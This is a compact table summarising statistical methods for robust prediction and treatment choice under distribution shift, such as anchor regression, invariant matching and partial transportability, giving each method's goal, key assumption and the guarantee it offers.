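| Goal | Method | Main assumption | Guarantee if it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose treatments without new outcomes | Effect-invariant policy | The effect given some covariates is the same everywhere | At least as good as the best fixed treatment |
| Predict under the worst shift | Anchor regression | Linear equations, with shifts of limited size in known directions | Lowest worst-case squared error of any linear predictor |
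| Predict well on average | Random level for each environment | New environments come from the same population, and differ only in level | Lowest average loss |
| Predict from new covariates | Invariant matching | A consequence of the outcome keeps the same equation | Error approaches that of the stable relation |
| Predict with a few new outcomes | Invariant subspace decomposition | The stable and varying directions stay the same | Lower expected error than using only the new outcomes |
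| Balance accuracy and stability | Invariance-guided regularisation | The range of shifts matches the chosen penalty | Best worst-case performance over that range |
| Bound a predictor's error | Partial transportability | The causal diagram is correct | An upper limit on the expected loss |
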